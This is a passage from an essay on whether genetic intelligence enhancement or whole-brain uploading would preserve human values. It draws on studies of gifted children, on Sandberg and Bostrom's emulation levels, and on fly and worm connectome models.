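Greater ability could be dangerous even if it didn't change anyone's values. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of ways that enhancing intelligence might backfire, Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly becomes as strong as an adult. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Clinics would select for IQ because psychologists can measure it, and the resulting people might be far better at inventing dangerous technologies without being any better at deciding whether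 to build them. Benson-Tilsen, who still favours enhancement, adds that people used to being the cleverest in the room might become overconfident.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to enhanced people, who would grow up and develop adult self-control. Edwards and colleagues also cite research linking intelligence with patience. But ordinary adult self-control may not be enough for someone with extraordinary abilities. *An Empirical Test of the Concept of the Adaptively Intelligent Attitude* found that people's attitudes towards using their intelligence well were related to wisdom but distinct from fluid intelligence. Selecting for fluid intelligence might therefore do little to improve those attitudes.

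Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, put the worry more concretely in a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post. Assuming a personal IQ of 145, Wei Dai estimated that about 11 million people were more intelligent, and that almost none of them were trying to reduce the risks from AI. Ten years earlier, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about AI, but this is no longer plausible. Wei Dai concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. After another commenter objected that 11 million was too high, Wei Dai revised the figure to 7.5 million, which hardly affects the argument.

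Intelligence could still make a difference even if the number is low. Suppose that 1,000 people worldwide work seriously on the problem and that half of them are among the 7.5 million. Then one in 15,000 of the very intelligent work on it, compared with one in 16 million of everyone else, so the very intelligent would be about a thousand times as likely to do so. Even at that rate, a million enhanced people would supply only about 67 more researchers, while many of the others might work on making AI more powerful. Some very intelligent people may also have considered the risk and judged it small, which wouldn't necessarily show a lack of wisdom.

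Benson-Tilsen was still thinking the question through, but expected to conclude that enhancing intelligence remains very valuable. On this view, learning to influence other traits, through good parenting or perhaps through genes, would also be very valuable, as would improving the culture in which enhanced children would grow up. Another commenter thought that wisdom might be easier to teach than intelligence but harder to select for. If so, parents and teachers would have to teach wisdom to children whose intelligence had been genetically enhanced.

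### Are values that change through reasoning lost or corrected?

Suppose Ruth left her parents' religion because she studied the history of its scriptures and decided that they were not what her parents believed them to be. One view is that she corrected a mistake. Her parents believed their religion because they cared about the truth and thought it was true. She applied the same concern more carefully and reached a different answer. Similarly, few people would say that a man had lost his values because he stopped beating his children on learning that it did them no good. He still cares how they turn out, which was his reason for beating them.

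On the other view, Ruth lost something even if her reasoning was perfect. For her parents, the faith was also a loyalty and a way of life, and an argument about manuscripts cannot show that a loyalty is mistaken. Good reasoners can also produce arguments for whatever they want to do. A clever son could persuade himself that his mother, whose memory is failing, wouldn't notice if he visited less often. He might be right, but most people would think he had come to care less.

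Philosophers have not found an agreed method for telling these cases apart. Wei Dai argues that how to reflect on values correctly is an unsolved problem, and that morality is in large part a competition for status. If so, some of what feels to clever people like moral insight may be skill at that competition. Edwards and colleagues caution that their own result reveals "only what smart people choose to believe".

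Rough checks can still help distinguish a correction from a loss. A change looks more like a correction if the argument for it also convinces less intelligent people who have nothing to gain, and if it would survive a change in fashion. It looks more like a loss if it suits the person making it, as with the son. Ruth's loss of faith cost her her family's approval, which slightly suggests a correction, although it pleased her neighbours.

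If people who change their values through reasoning are correcting mistakes, then when enhanced people abandon their parents' doctrines, that doesn't count against genetic enhancement and might count in its favor. An upload that kept every opinion the original person held when scanned would then be worse off, because it could never correct its mistakes.

If value changes reached through reasoning count as losses, both enhancement and uploading risk them. An upload made more intelligent, or given more time to think, would come across the same arguments as an enhanced person. Uploading would preserve more only if the copy stayed about as able as the original and did not reason itself out of its beliefs, but it would then lack much of the extra ability that was the reason for making it.

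Damage to someone's values that involves no reasoning is a loss on either view. The upload of Ruth's father feels nothing when she calls, but it has not learned anything about her that would justify its indifference. The same would be true of an enhanced child who cared less about other people because of a side effect of the genetic variants the clinic selected.

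## Can families and societies pass on values to far more intelligent children?

A child with ordinary human drives still has to learn from other people that promises should be kept and that strangers matter. Adults do most of this teaching while they understand more than the child does, and a large gain in intelligence would shorten that period. *Exceptionally Gifted Children* (Gross, 2006) cites a 1930 estimate that a six-year-old with an IQ of 180 thinks about as well as an average eleven-year-old, and at eleven nearly as well as an average high-school graduate. The parents of such a child would have perhaps ten years before the child could out-argue them.

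### How values reach a child

Attachment probably depends least on the parents' intelligence. Babies bond with whoever feeds and comforts them, and genetic differences in IQ barely show at age two, so the bond would form before the child could outthink its parents. The bond also seems to last. Gross followed 60 young Australians with IQs of 160 or more for two decades, and most scored at or near the top of the scale on a questionnaire about how they felt about themselves at home.

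Children also imitate the people they love and admire, and a father's patience can be worth copying even if he isn't clever. But a nine-year-old who keeps finding mistakes in his explanations of how the world works may start to discount his views on right and wrong as well. She would then imitate other people instead, perhaps a writer or a stranger online, and her parents might not know whom.

Correction is more fragile, because parents have to notice what a child did wrong and then give a reason or a penalty that the child accepts. One boy in Gross's study, Ian, read like a twelve-year-old before he was six. At school he used what he called his "camouflage vocabulary", a close imitation of the way his five-year-old classmates talked. Other children in the study hid their ability for most of their school careers. They did it to be liked, but a child who can keep up that act could presumably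 also hide cruelty. But a highly gifted child can understand the reason for a rule years earlier than most, so parents with good reasons might have less correcting to do.

Children learn fairness partly from equals, who can refuse to play with them. A six-year-old who thinks like an eleven-year-old has few equals, since classmates are easy to manipulate and eleven-year-olds rarely want a six-year-old around. Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist who from 1916 to 1939 studied New York children with IQs above 180, found that their social difficulties were worst between the ages of four and nine. She thought an IQ between 125 and 155 was best for getting on with others.

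Schools teach values mostly through how they treat people, so a pupil who spends years on work she has already mastered may conclude that the school's other demands are pointless too. Adult institutions are less exposed to this problem because they don't need anyone cleverer than the people they restrain. A tax office can catch an accountant who is brighter than any of its inspectors because it has records, time and other people's statements to compare.

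### Why society's influence might weaken

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that very intelligent enhanced people would fall outside the range that society is used to dealing with. Society would therefore be worse at instilling ethics in them, at giving them empathy, peers and suitable work, and at understanding what they were doing. It would also find it harder to tell when they were mistaken or lying, and to punish them. Benson-Tilsen adds that society might not meet their standards. People who see clearly how badly the world is run may decide that it needs drastic change immediately, whatever the risk.

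The way others treat enhanced people could make this worse. If enhancement is controversial, enhanced people might face persecution and become selfish, nihilistic or reckless in response. Being cleverer than everyone around them could also make them overconfident, including about when to break rules, and unwilling to take advice. An early cohort might form a close community whose members shared the same blind spots and seldom corrected each other, while everyone else trusted them too much to object. The same society could both persecute them and trust them too much, if schoolmates bullied them as children and governments deferred to them as adults.

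Benson-Tilsen aimed to collect every plausible objection and does not believe all of them. None comes with data, but several imply predictions that we can compare with the lives of very able people.

### What became of very able children

The oldest large study of gifted children began in California in 1921. Since about 1850, doctors and educational theorists had warned that precocious children would become stupid or insane, and the psychologist Lewis Terman wanted to find out what sort of adults they became. His team searched a school population of about 250,000 for at least 1,000 children well inside the top 1% (Terman and Oden, 1947, *The Gifted Child Grows Up*). In most grades, each teacher named the three brightest pupils and the youngest pupil in the class, and the team then used intelligence tests to narrow the list.

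Terman relied on teachers to find gifted children, so his search may have missed those whose relations with adults were worst. Terman and Oden mention that some teachers resented pupils with very high IQs, and that some of those pupils pretended to be ignorant in class. The sample also included few poor and almost no non-white children, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep on Giving*. Terman wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects, and Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* describes him as their mentor and confidant. Their adult success is therefore poor evidence about able people without an eminent professor's support. His childhood data are more informative. Among those with IQs of 170 or more, parents and teachers described 60% of the boys and 73% of the girls as solitary or poor mixers. Terman thought that most of them preferred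 to be alone.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is a better guide. It has tracked more than 5,000 people since 1971, according to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness* (2022). Its researchers gave twelve-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and followed those who did exceptionally well. The most able group scored at a level that only one child in 10,000 reaches.

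*Academic Acceleration in Gifted Youth and Fruitless Concerns Regarding Psychological Well-Being* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) analysed surveys of 1,636 study members at about age 50. The typical member was happier and more satisfied with life than the average American adult. Skipping grades or taking college courses early was practically unrelated to overall well-being, with correlations of −0.06 and 0.03 for the two measures of acceleration. Members could also keep a $20 payment for taking part or donate it to summer courses for talented children from poor homes, and 67% donated it. This was a weak test of altruism, since many of them earned over $100,000 a year and the money went to children much like their younger selves.

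The same surveys give some direct evidence on values, and people in the one-in-10,000 group seem to care about much the same things as everyone else. About four in five were married at 50. Asked what made life worth living, 68% of the men and 75% of the women mentioned family, while 18% of the men and 25% of the women mentioned work. The differences between men's and women's priorities resembled those in the general population.

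The well-being results call for caution because only about half of the top group supplied enough data, and people whose lives have gone badly may be less inclined to answer surveys. Well-being is also different from goodness, and nobody asked the members' employees, rivals or former spouses how they behaved. Research on younger people has a similar sampling problem. A review, *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, reports no average difference in life satisfaction between gifted and other young people, but *High Cognitive Ability and Mental Health* points out that many such studies recruit from summer schools and similar programmes, which unhappy or unnoticed children are less likely to attend.

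Gross's results are less encouraging. Of her 60 subjects, 17 finished school at least three years early, and all of them had formed warm and lasting friendships. Of the 33 who stayed with their age group, several had serious and continuing trouble keeping friends, and two needed treatment for severe depression. Gross blames the schools, but she had no control group, and the schools did not choose at random which children to move up. They tended to favor children who were also funny, musical or good at sport, and hesitated over those with more unusual passions, such as Ian's for maps, so some of the 17 would probably have made friends even if they had not been moved up.

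The American and Australian findings may both be right, since loneliness at 25 can fade by 50. Even in the top American group, the average age on leaving school was 17.2, so few members had moved through school as fast as Gross's 17 accelerated students. The American study therefore provides little evidence about how such rapid acceleration affects a child.

Gross's data partly support Benson-Tilsen on overconfidence. Children who stayed with their age group rated their own academic ability more than one SD above the average for their age. Those who had moved up two or more years rated theirs between zero and 0.7 SDs above it, though most still came top of their new classes. Gross suggests that harder work had shown them how much they had left to learn. If so, overconfidence comes less from being the cleverest in the room than from never meeting a problem that is too hard. It also doesn't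 seem to last into middle age. Bernstein and colleagues' subjects scored about average on a scale that covers self-esteem and belief in one's own effectiveness.

Very able people also do not all end up thinking alike. Brasher (2019) reports on a study of nearly 700 gifted adolescents whose personal values and test scores together predicted the different fields in which they would be eminent by age 50, so their values evidently still varied a good deal. But these people grew up scattered among ordinary families and schools, whereas an early cohort of enhanced children might know each other from infancy and have parents with a lot in common.

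Isolated children need company at their own level, and Noreen, Lubinski and Benbow (2025) found that able adults recalled wanting more advanced and challenging work at school. A special school for enhanced children would provide both, but it would also create the closed group that Benson-Tilsen fears. Moving these children into classes of older, unenhanced pupils seems safer, because they would have friends outside that group who could still keep up with them.

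### Where these people stop being a guide

An enhanced person with average parents and a 50-point gain would have an IQ of about 150. That is below the range of Gross's study but within the range of the two American ones, so their mostly reassuring results apply to the person's own level of ability. They apply less well to the family, because very able children usually have able parents. If the IQs of parents and children correlate at 0.45, the parents of a child at 150 will average about 122, a gap of 28 points, compared with about 50 in the enhanced family. Neither American study was designed to test how well parents correct a child who is that far ahead of them.

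Only about one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160 (+4 SDs), so there is hardly anyone to study beyond that point. If parents with IQs of 130 had a child who gained 50 points, the child's IQ would be about 180. Perhaps 400 people alive have reached that level, and researchers could not reliably identify them because ordinary tests don't go that high.

Some scores in Gross's study look higher than this but are not comparable. When a child scored above the top of the test's tables, Gross worked out a mental age. Ian's mental age was exactly twice his real age, and another boy, Chris, had one slightly more than twice his, which corresponds to an IQ of about 200 on the old definition. If scores on that test followed a bell curve, only about one person in five billion would reach 200. Australia had 16 million people at the time, so it is very unlikely that two of them were really that exceptional.

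### How much do values change anyway?

Beren Millidge argues that human values have not been stable over history. By the standards of almost any past society, ours has lost its values. Our belief that this change was progress proves little, because people tend to approve of whatever values they end up with. Millidge expects enhanced people's values to drift in the same way.

This is a good argument against the view that having a human brain guarantees today's values, but it applies equally to a world in which nobody enhances their children. The relevant measure is how much more values would change with enhancement than without it.

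Values can change greatly even without genetic enhancement. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, and support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, found a slower shift in western Europe. In the early 1970s, people who put order and stable prices first outnumbered those who put free speech and a say in government first by roughly four to one. By about 2000 the groups were nearly equal in size, largely because younger generations had replaced older ones.

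We can compare this with enhancement by treating opinion on same-sex marriage as a bell curve, with everyone past a certain point in favour. For support to rise from 27% to 71%, the whole curve has to move by about 1.17 SDs, or 0.043 SDs a year. The Minnesota sibling data implied that a gain of 50 IQ points would move someone's politics by about 0.87 SDs, which equals about twenty years of change at this rate. A gain of 5 points would equal about two years.

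Parents and children are typically about thirty years apart, so on issues like these, a child with 50 extra points might differ from its parents roughly as much as people today differ from their grandparents. Many families would find that hard, but most grandparents and grandchildren recognise each other as decent people. The comparison makes enhancement look somewhat better than it should, because attitudes to same-sex marriage are among the fastest-changing that pollsters have recorded. Attitudes to kindness or honesty have probably changed much less, so a shift of the same size in those would be far more alarming.

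If only one child in a hundred gained 50 points, the average for the whole generation would move by less than 0.01 SDs. The change would appear as a gap between people of the same age. That is less like ordinary generational change, in which the old and the young influence each other. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, could not have risen so quickly if many older people had not changed their minds, often after someone they loved came out. They didn't need to follow a difficult argument to do so.

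Enhanced people might have reasons that others could not understand or rebut, so the rest of society could only choose whether to trust them. Benson-Tilsen worries that unenhanced people who felt they had no say in the future might stop acting on their values. Those values would then lose influence even where enhanced people did not object to them.

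## How much of the brain must be copied to keep personality and motivation?

An upload would not need parents or schools to teach it values, but it would keep only what the scan recorded and the model reproduced. A good enough microscope would capture all of a person's character if it lay entirely in which neurons connect to which. But if character also depends on chemistry that the microscope misses, an upload could have the person's memories and still want different things.

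### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain. The list came out of a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007. The second column of the table follows the paper, and the remarks on motivation are inferences from it.

| Level | What the model represents | What it leaves out | What that could mean for motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
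| 1. Computational modules | Mental functions, written as ordinary software | The brain's own workings | The model wants whatever the programmer wrote in |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections all humans share | Individual neurons | Generic drives at best, nothing of a particular person |
| 3. Population averages | Average activity of groups of neurons | Single cells and the timing of their spikes | General habits might appear, but particular attachments would blur |
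| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, when they fire, and the state of their synapses | Ion channels and most chemistry | Learned associations could survive, but hunger and mood stay fixed unless someone adds them |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, and how modulators have altered each cell | The rise and fall of the chemicals themselves | Moods affect cells correctly, but someone has to script when they come and go |
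| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | Proteins and gene activity | Moods and appetites can change by themselves, but lasting effects of stress or love may not form |
| 7. Proteome | Amounts of proteins and activity of genes | How proteins join up and where they sit in the cell | Most long-term changes in drives could happen |
| 8–9. Protein complexes | The state and position of groups of proteins | Random movements of single molecules | Matters if synapses store drives in molecular switches |
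| 10–11. Molecules and quantum effects | Practically everything physical | Little or nothing | No known feature of motivation needs this much |

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on scale separation, meaning that details below some level stop mattering. Computers have this property, so one can copy what a chip does by tracking the ones and zeros and ignoring the electric currents. Turbulent water lacks it, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. The brain probably has some scale separation, since people's characters survive the constant random jostling of its molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if a model's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, nobody could in practice tell the model from the original. But a modelling error may not average out as noise does. If a model made every dopamine signal 5% too weak, the fault might be undetectable on any one day but still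 produce, over years, someone who cared slightly less about everything.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who introduced the list, thought capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and capturing everything a neuron computes would probably take level 6 or deeper. These were guesses by a small group of enthusiasts. The assumption about detail in a later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute came from the same workshop, so the model adds no independent evidence.

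To count as a success, an "individual brain emulation" only has to be more like the original brain than like any other, and to keep most of its memories and skills. The upload of Ruth's father that feels nothing when she calls could meet this standard, because it could still have most of his memories and skills and resemble him more than anyone else.

Zanichelli and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 and still don't know whether a faithful emulation needs glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators, particular proteins or the electrical junctions between cells. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of their report, lists what a model must have to count as a minimal emulation. It must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate wiring diagram, distinguish types of cell, treat each neuron as at least a simple spiking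 unit, and run at the timescale of spikes. Neuromodulators and learning are not on that list, so a model could qualify as a minimal emulation without having moods or being able to learn.

### What the wiring predicts in flies

Today's whole-brain models of the fruit fly are at level 4. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the best known of them, with about 127,400 neurons that all follow the same rule. An incoming spike pushes a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and if it gets 7 millivolts above rest the neuron fires and resets. In symbols,

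dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

where v is the voltage and g is the input. When a spike arrives, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse in the connection, then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Because the voltage responds slowly while the input fades, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 is the only number the team adjusted, and the equation has no term for hunger or mood.

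The researchers mainly tested whether the model could predict which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. Exciting the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the correct motor neuron every time. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, this happened in only one simulation out of 100, so the result depended on the measured wiring.

Shiu and colleagues were able to check 164 of their model's predictions against real flies, and 91% were right, although this slightly overstates how well the model predicts. In the largest test, they switched on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis. The model identified 10 of the 14 and raised one false alarm, so it was right about 101 of the 106, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. Without this test, the model's accuracy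 was 84%, which is still remarkable for a model with one adjustable number.

The model's mistakes matter more for motivation than its successes. Usnea neurons strongly affect feeding in real flies but had almost no effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that these neurons work through neuropeptides, small protein fragments neurons release as signals. When they blocked an enzyme that Usnea neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though those neurons were silent. Another type, Phantom, probably works by inhibiting neurons that are already active. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit.

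The model also omits the fly's internal state. In a living fly, hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to, and thirst adjusts the water-sensing neurons. In the simulation, the researchers set how strongly those neurons fire, so any effect of hunger or thirst has to come from their settings.

### Giving the wiring a body

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same equation and numbers to another fly, whose wiring diagram includes the nerve cord that controls the legs. They put the resulting network of 172,433 neurons into a simulated body without any training. Two hand-written rules connect the network to the body: smells and approaching objects set the firing of the sensory neurons, and the firing of the leg neurons moves the legs. The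 output of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, also steers the turns.

Twenty simulated flies, each with different starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources hidden behind walls and reached 95% of them. When Minnick and colleagues rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached 18%. When they replayed the original flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%. The intact and rewired flies had the same hand-written rules, so the rules can't explain the difference between them. The researchers also let dopamine weaken the synapses leading out of the mushroom body. A fly trained this way on an odour turned away from it instead of approaching.

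This is the strongest result so far for the view that wiring is enough. Without any training, a wiring diagram produced something that looks like wanting to reach a smell, and a simple learning rule turned it into something that looks like dislike. A fly's attraction to an odour is very different from a father's love for his daughter, but both presumably depend on neurons that mark some things as worth approaching.

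Results were more mixed in tests without the body. Minnick and colleagues chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour other biologists had already established, and wrote down the criteria for success beforehand. Seven passed outright. Some of the others showed what was missing. For instance, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not excite the jumping muscle's motor neuron through the 13 chemical synapses in the diagram. In a living fly, the two cells also share an electrical junction, which the diagram leaves out. The pathway worked once the team added a substitute by hand.

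A thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water, and the model of Shiu and colleagues reproduced this response. In the new model, which used the same settings but a different fly's wiring, water had no effect. Neither model includes thirst, so the earlier success was not evidence that the model had captured the drive.

Background activity could reverse the effect of a connection. In an otherwise silent network, exciting a steering neuron on one side strengthened the signal to the legs on that side, which turned the simulated fly in the wrong direction. When the researchers gave every neuron a little random activity, the same steering neuron weakened the signal instead, as it seems to do in living flies. This effect fell just short of the threshold they had set. An upload with a perfect wiring diagram but the wrong level of background activity might therefore have some preferences reversed.

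The model's sense of smell needed a repair before the learning could work properly. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells. In the model it activated 68%, and two quite different odours activated nearly the same ones. Once the network had been activated, about two-thirds of these cells kept firing with no odour present. This may have been partly because software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images had labelled a large inhibitory cell as excitatory. Minnick and colleagues brought the activity into the normal range by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, using other biologists' measurements from real flies to decide how far to cut it.

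### Signals that bypass the wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. It allows a more direct test than the fly does, because researchers can stimulate one neuron and watch nearly all the others in its head. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this in 113 worms. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310.

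Randi and colleagues then compared the sizes of the responses with the predictions of a model based on the wiring diagram. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more. But across all the responses, the model's R², a measure of predictive accuracy, was below zero, which means that guessing the average for every pair would have been more accurate. The fit was still poor after they adjusted the strength and sign of every known connection to match their measurements as well as possible, so incorrect strengths and signs were only part of the problem.

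Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a suitable receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that are bad at releasing these chemicals, and the wiring diagram predicted their responses somewhat better than those of normal worms. They found 53 pairs of neurons, 4% of the reliable connections, that responded in normal worms but not in mutants, which suggests that those pairs communicate only outside synapses. Randi and colleagues consider 4% a lower bound. These chemicals can also reverse the effect that the wiring suggests. The heat-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but excites it with a neuropeptide.

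Maps of where the worm *C. elegans* makes signalling chemicals and their receptors indicate how many links between neurons are possible outside synapses. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used gene activity to map signalling by some neuropeptides and by monoamines, the family that includes dopamine and serotonin. They found that this signalling occurs mostly between cells not joined by a synapse. A later map, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, found a dense network whose hubs include several neurons that biologists have hardly studied. According to *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025), the average worm neuron has about 8 links through synapses and about 79 outside them, so it could in principle signal to a quarter of the nervous system without a synapse.

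These results probably exaggerate the problem for a human upload. A worm is a millimetre long, so a chemical released anywhere in its head soon reaches everything else there. Randi and colleagues point out that in a larger brain such signals may be slower, weaker and more local. Simulations cited by Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that cells can detect the dopamine from a single synapse up to about 0.02 millimetres away. The worms in the experiment were also immobilised and less active than normal, and the wiring-based model relied on assumptions that could be wrong.

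Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, although the worms behave in much the same way. A nervous system that tolerates so much variation might also tolerate many copying errors. But worms show little individuality, so this is better evidence that a faulty copy would preserve behavior common to the species than that it would preserve an individual's distinctive behavior.

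### Chemistry and slow change

Proteins in a male fruit fly's seminal fluid make the female reject males and lay more eggs after mating. Her motivation changes even though her wiring probably changes little in so short a time. Flies kept alone also change, becoming more aggressive and sleeping badly. A scan would record either fly in only one state, so a model would need the chemistry that moves the fly between states to reproduce the change.

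The human brain uses far more chemicals than any current model includes. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. They expected biologists to find about 50 more transmitters, because the human genome contained receptors whose matching chemicals were still unknown. They thought a whole-brain emulation would probably have to model all of these chemical interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood and learning. Progress since then has mostly been in measurement. Zanichelli and colleagues describe sensors that show dopamine, serotonin and several other transmitters in living animals, but these sensors cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of known signals. Simulations of the worm C. elegans still leave out neuropeptides.

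Simulating hormone levels looks easier than simulating how each group of brain cells responds to a hormone such as testosterone or cortisol. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecule, whose levels mostly take seconds or longer to change, so a simulated body could supply them to an upload's brain without much computing.

Glia make up roughly half the cells in a human brain, and an experiment on young zebrafish suggests that modellers could be wrong to treat them as passive filler, as they usually do. Mu and colleagues (2019) put the fish in a virtual world in which swimming got them nowhere. After a while the fish gave up, rested, and then tried again. A signal built up in their glia with each failed attempt, and when the researchers disabled those cells, the fish kept struggling for longer. If human glia do anything similar, a model without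 them might preserve all of a person's goals but change how long the person persists with them.

Benson-Tilsen argues that scientists have some grasp of what happens inside a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take longer than about five seconds, and that the kind of thinking people care about depends on these slower processes. Emulation researchers mostly neglect them because the fast ones are already hard enough. Attempts to predict the worm's brain activity support this. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and their predictions held up for about 20 seconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, extending that to about two minutes, which is still much shorter than grief or ambition lasts, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

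Some of these gaps threaten values more than others. If a scan failed to record the brain's serotonin level at death, the upload would probably lose very little, because the level changes from hour to hour and the brain keeps readjusting it. Failing to record the number of serotonin receptors on each kind of cell would be worse. Those numbers help determine where the level settles and what effect it has, so they presumably contribute to whether someone is anxious or easygoing. Electron microscopes record hardly any of this information. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can make out synapses, can also show particular proteins, but only those that have been labeled.

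### What survives when the brain falls silent

Surgery on the main artery near the heart provides some of the best evidence that a static scan could capture a person's character. Surgeons sometimes cool the patient to around 18°C and stop the circulation, often for half an hour. At that temperature, electrodes on the scalp usually detect no brain activity. Some patients have strokes or other complications, but most wake up with their memories and, as far as their families can tell, their personalities. A team at Yale compared patients in mentally demanding jobs who had this procedure with similar patients whose operations did not require it, and found no difference in how well they functioned afterwards.

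Personality must therefore survive in something that doesn't depend on continuous electrical activity. This helps uploading, because a preserved brain has no electrical activity either. A scan would not need to record which neurons were firing when the person died.

Cooling a patient for surgery stops the brain's electrical activity but leaves the receptors, ion channels, hormones and active genes roughly as they were, and they function again when the patient warms up. The evidence from surgery is therefore as compatible with level 7 as with level 4, and doesn't show that copying the wiring is enough. A scan of the wiring would leave out most of the brain's chemistry, and surgeons have never tested whether a patient could recover without it.

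Separate evidence suggests that wiring holds at least some individual character. Flies with the same genes, raised in the same conditions, still differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right and in how much they like light, and these differences last for days. Linneweber and colleagues (2020) traced one such difference, how directly a fly walks towards an object it can see, to how the wiring of a single group of visual neurons differs between the left and right sides. A good wiring diagram would preserve this kind of detail, but a habit of walking straight is more like a skill than a value.

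Neuroscientists are divided on how much a structural scan would retain. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them. About 70% agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but respondents reached no consensus on which physical features, or what scale of detail, were critical. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that anyone could ever read a memory from a static map of a brain, and the same chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough for a working emulation. Respondents expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045 and of a human around 2125. Memory specialists held much the same views as the rest.

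The survey was about memory, and motivation may be harder to preserve. You may need only the right connections to remember that someone betrayed you, but staying angry about it also requires a body that tenses and a brain that responds to stress hormones.

### The parts beneath the cortex

Some advocates of enhancement, including Benson-Tilsen, expect more value drift from uploading than from enhancement, partly because the structures beneath the cortex, which produce much of a person's motivation, are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers in a hurry would probably model these structures last and least accurately, and fill the gaps by trial and error.

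Biologists can now check the claim about variety, because they have catalogued the brain's cells by which genes are active in each. Siletti and colleagues (2023) examined more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three human donors. They sorted them into 461 groups and 3,313 subgroups, and found that neurons were especially diverse in the midbrain and hindbrain, well below the cortex. Yao and colleagues (2023) identified 5,322 groups of cells in the mouse brain. They found many more types of neuron in the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, than in the upper part, which includes the cortex. The types in the lower part resemble each other closely, while those in the upper part differ sharply.

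So Benson-Tilsen seems to be right that the lower structures have more kinds of cell. These types closely resemble each other. If two differ in only a few genes, a modeller might be able to treat them as one, and the number of types would then overstate the work needed. But the mouse atlas also shows great variety in which neuropeptides the cells produce, and two neighbouring cells that were alike in most other respects could use different ones, one to promote hunger and the other satiety. Treating those cells as one type would badly disrupt the upload's appetite.

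An atlas of active genes also doesn't show how each type of cell behaves. To learn that, researchers have to record from living cells, which has been difficult even in the worm. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, includes 136 neurons, but its developers checked only five of them individually against electrical recordings and inferred the rest from similar cells. Recording from thousands of human cell types would be an enormous project, and many of the cells lie deep in the brain, where surgeons rarely have a reason to put an electrode. The human atlas also came from just three people, so it provides little evidence of how these cells differ between a timid person and a bold one.

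The problem is more manageable than Benson-Tilsen suggests. The hypothalamus is only about four cubic centimetres, or a third of 1% of the brain, so scanning it in great detail would take little work compared with scanning the cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow for different levels of detail in different parts of one emulation, so a team could model the cortex as a spiking network and the hypothalamus and brainstem down to their proteins. Other mammals have much the same drives, so experiments on mice could supply some of the missing measurements. If engineers knew in advance that the lower structures mattered most for values, they could start there.

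The worry about trial and error is harder to answer, because modellers already work that way. Shiu and colleagues adjusted their model's one free parameter until its feeding neuron responded properly to sugar. Minnick and colleagues weakened a class of synapse until the smell centre looked normal. Both teams had a measurement to aim at and reported what they changed. A human emulation would have a vast number of unknown settings, and the team would be most likely to notice errors in those that affected speech, memory or problem-solving. A setting that determined how much the upload enjoyed other people's company could be badly wrong without impairing any of these. After enough adjustments, the upload might converse fluently while its unexamined settings were largely a matter of luck.

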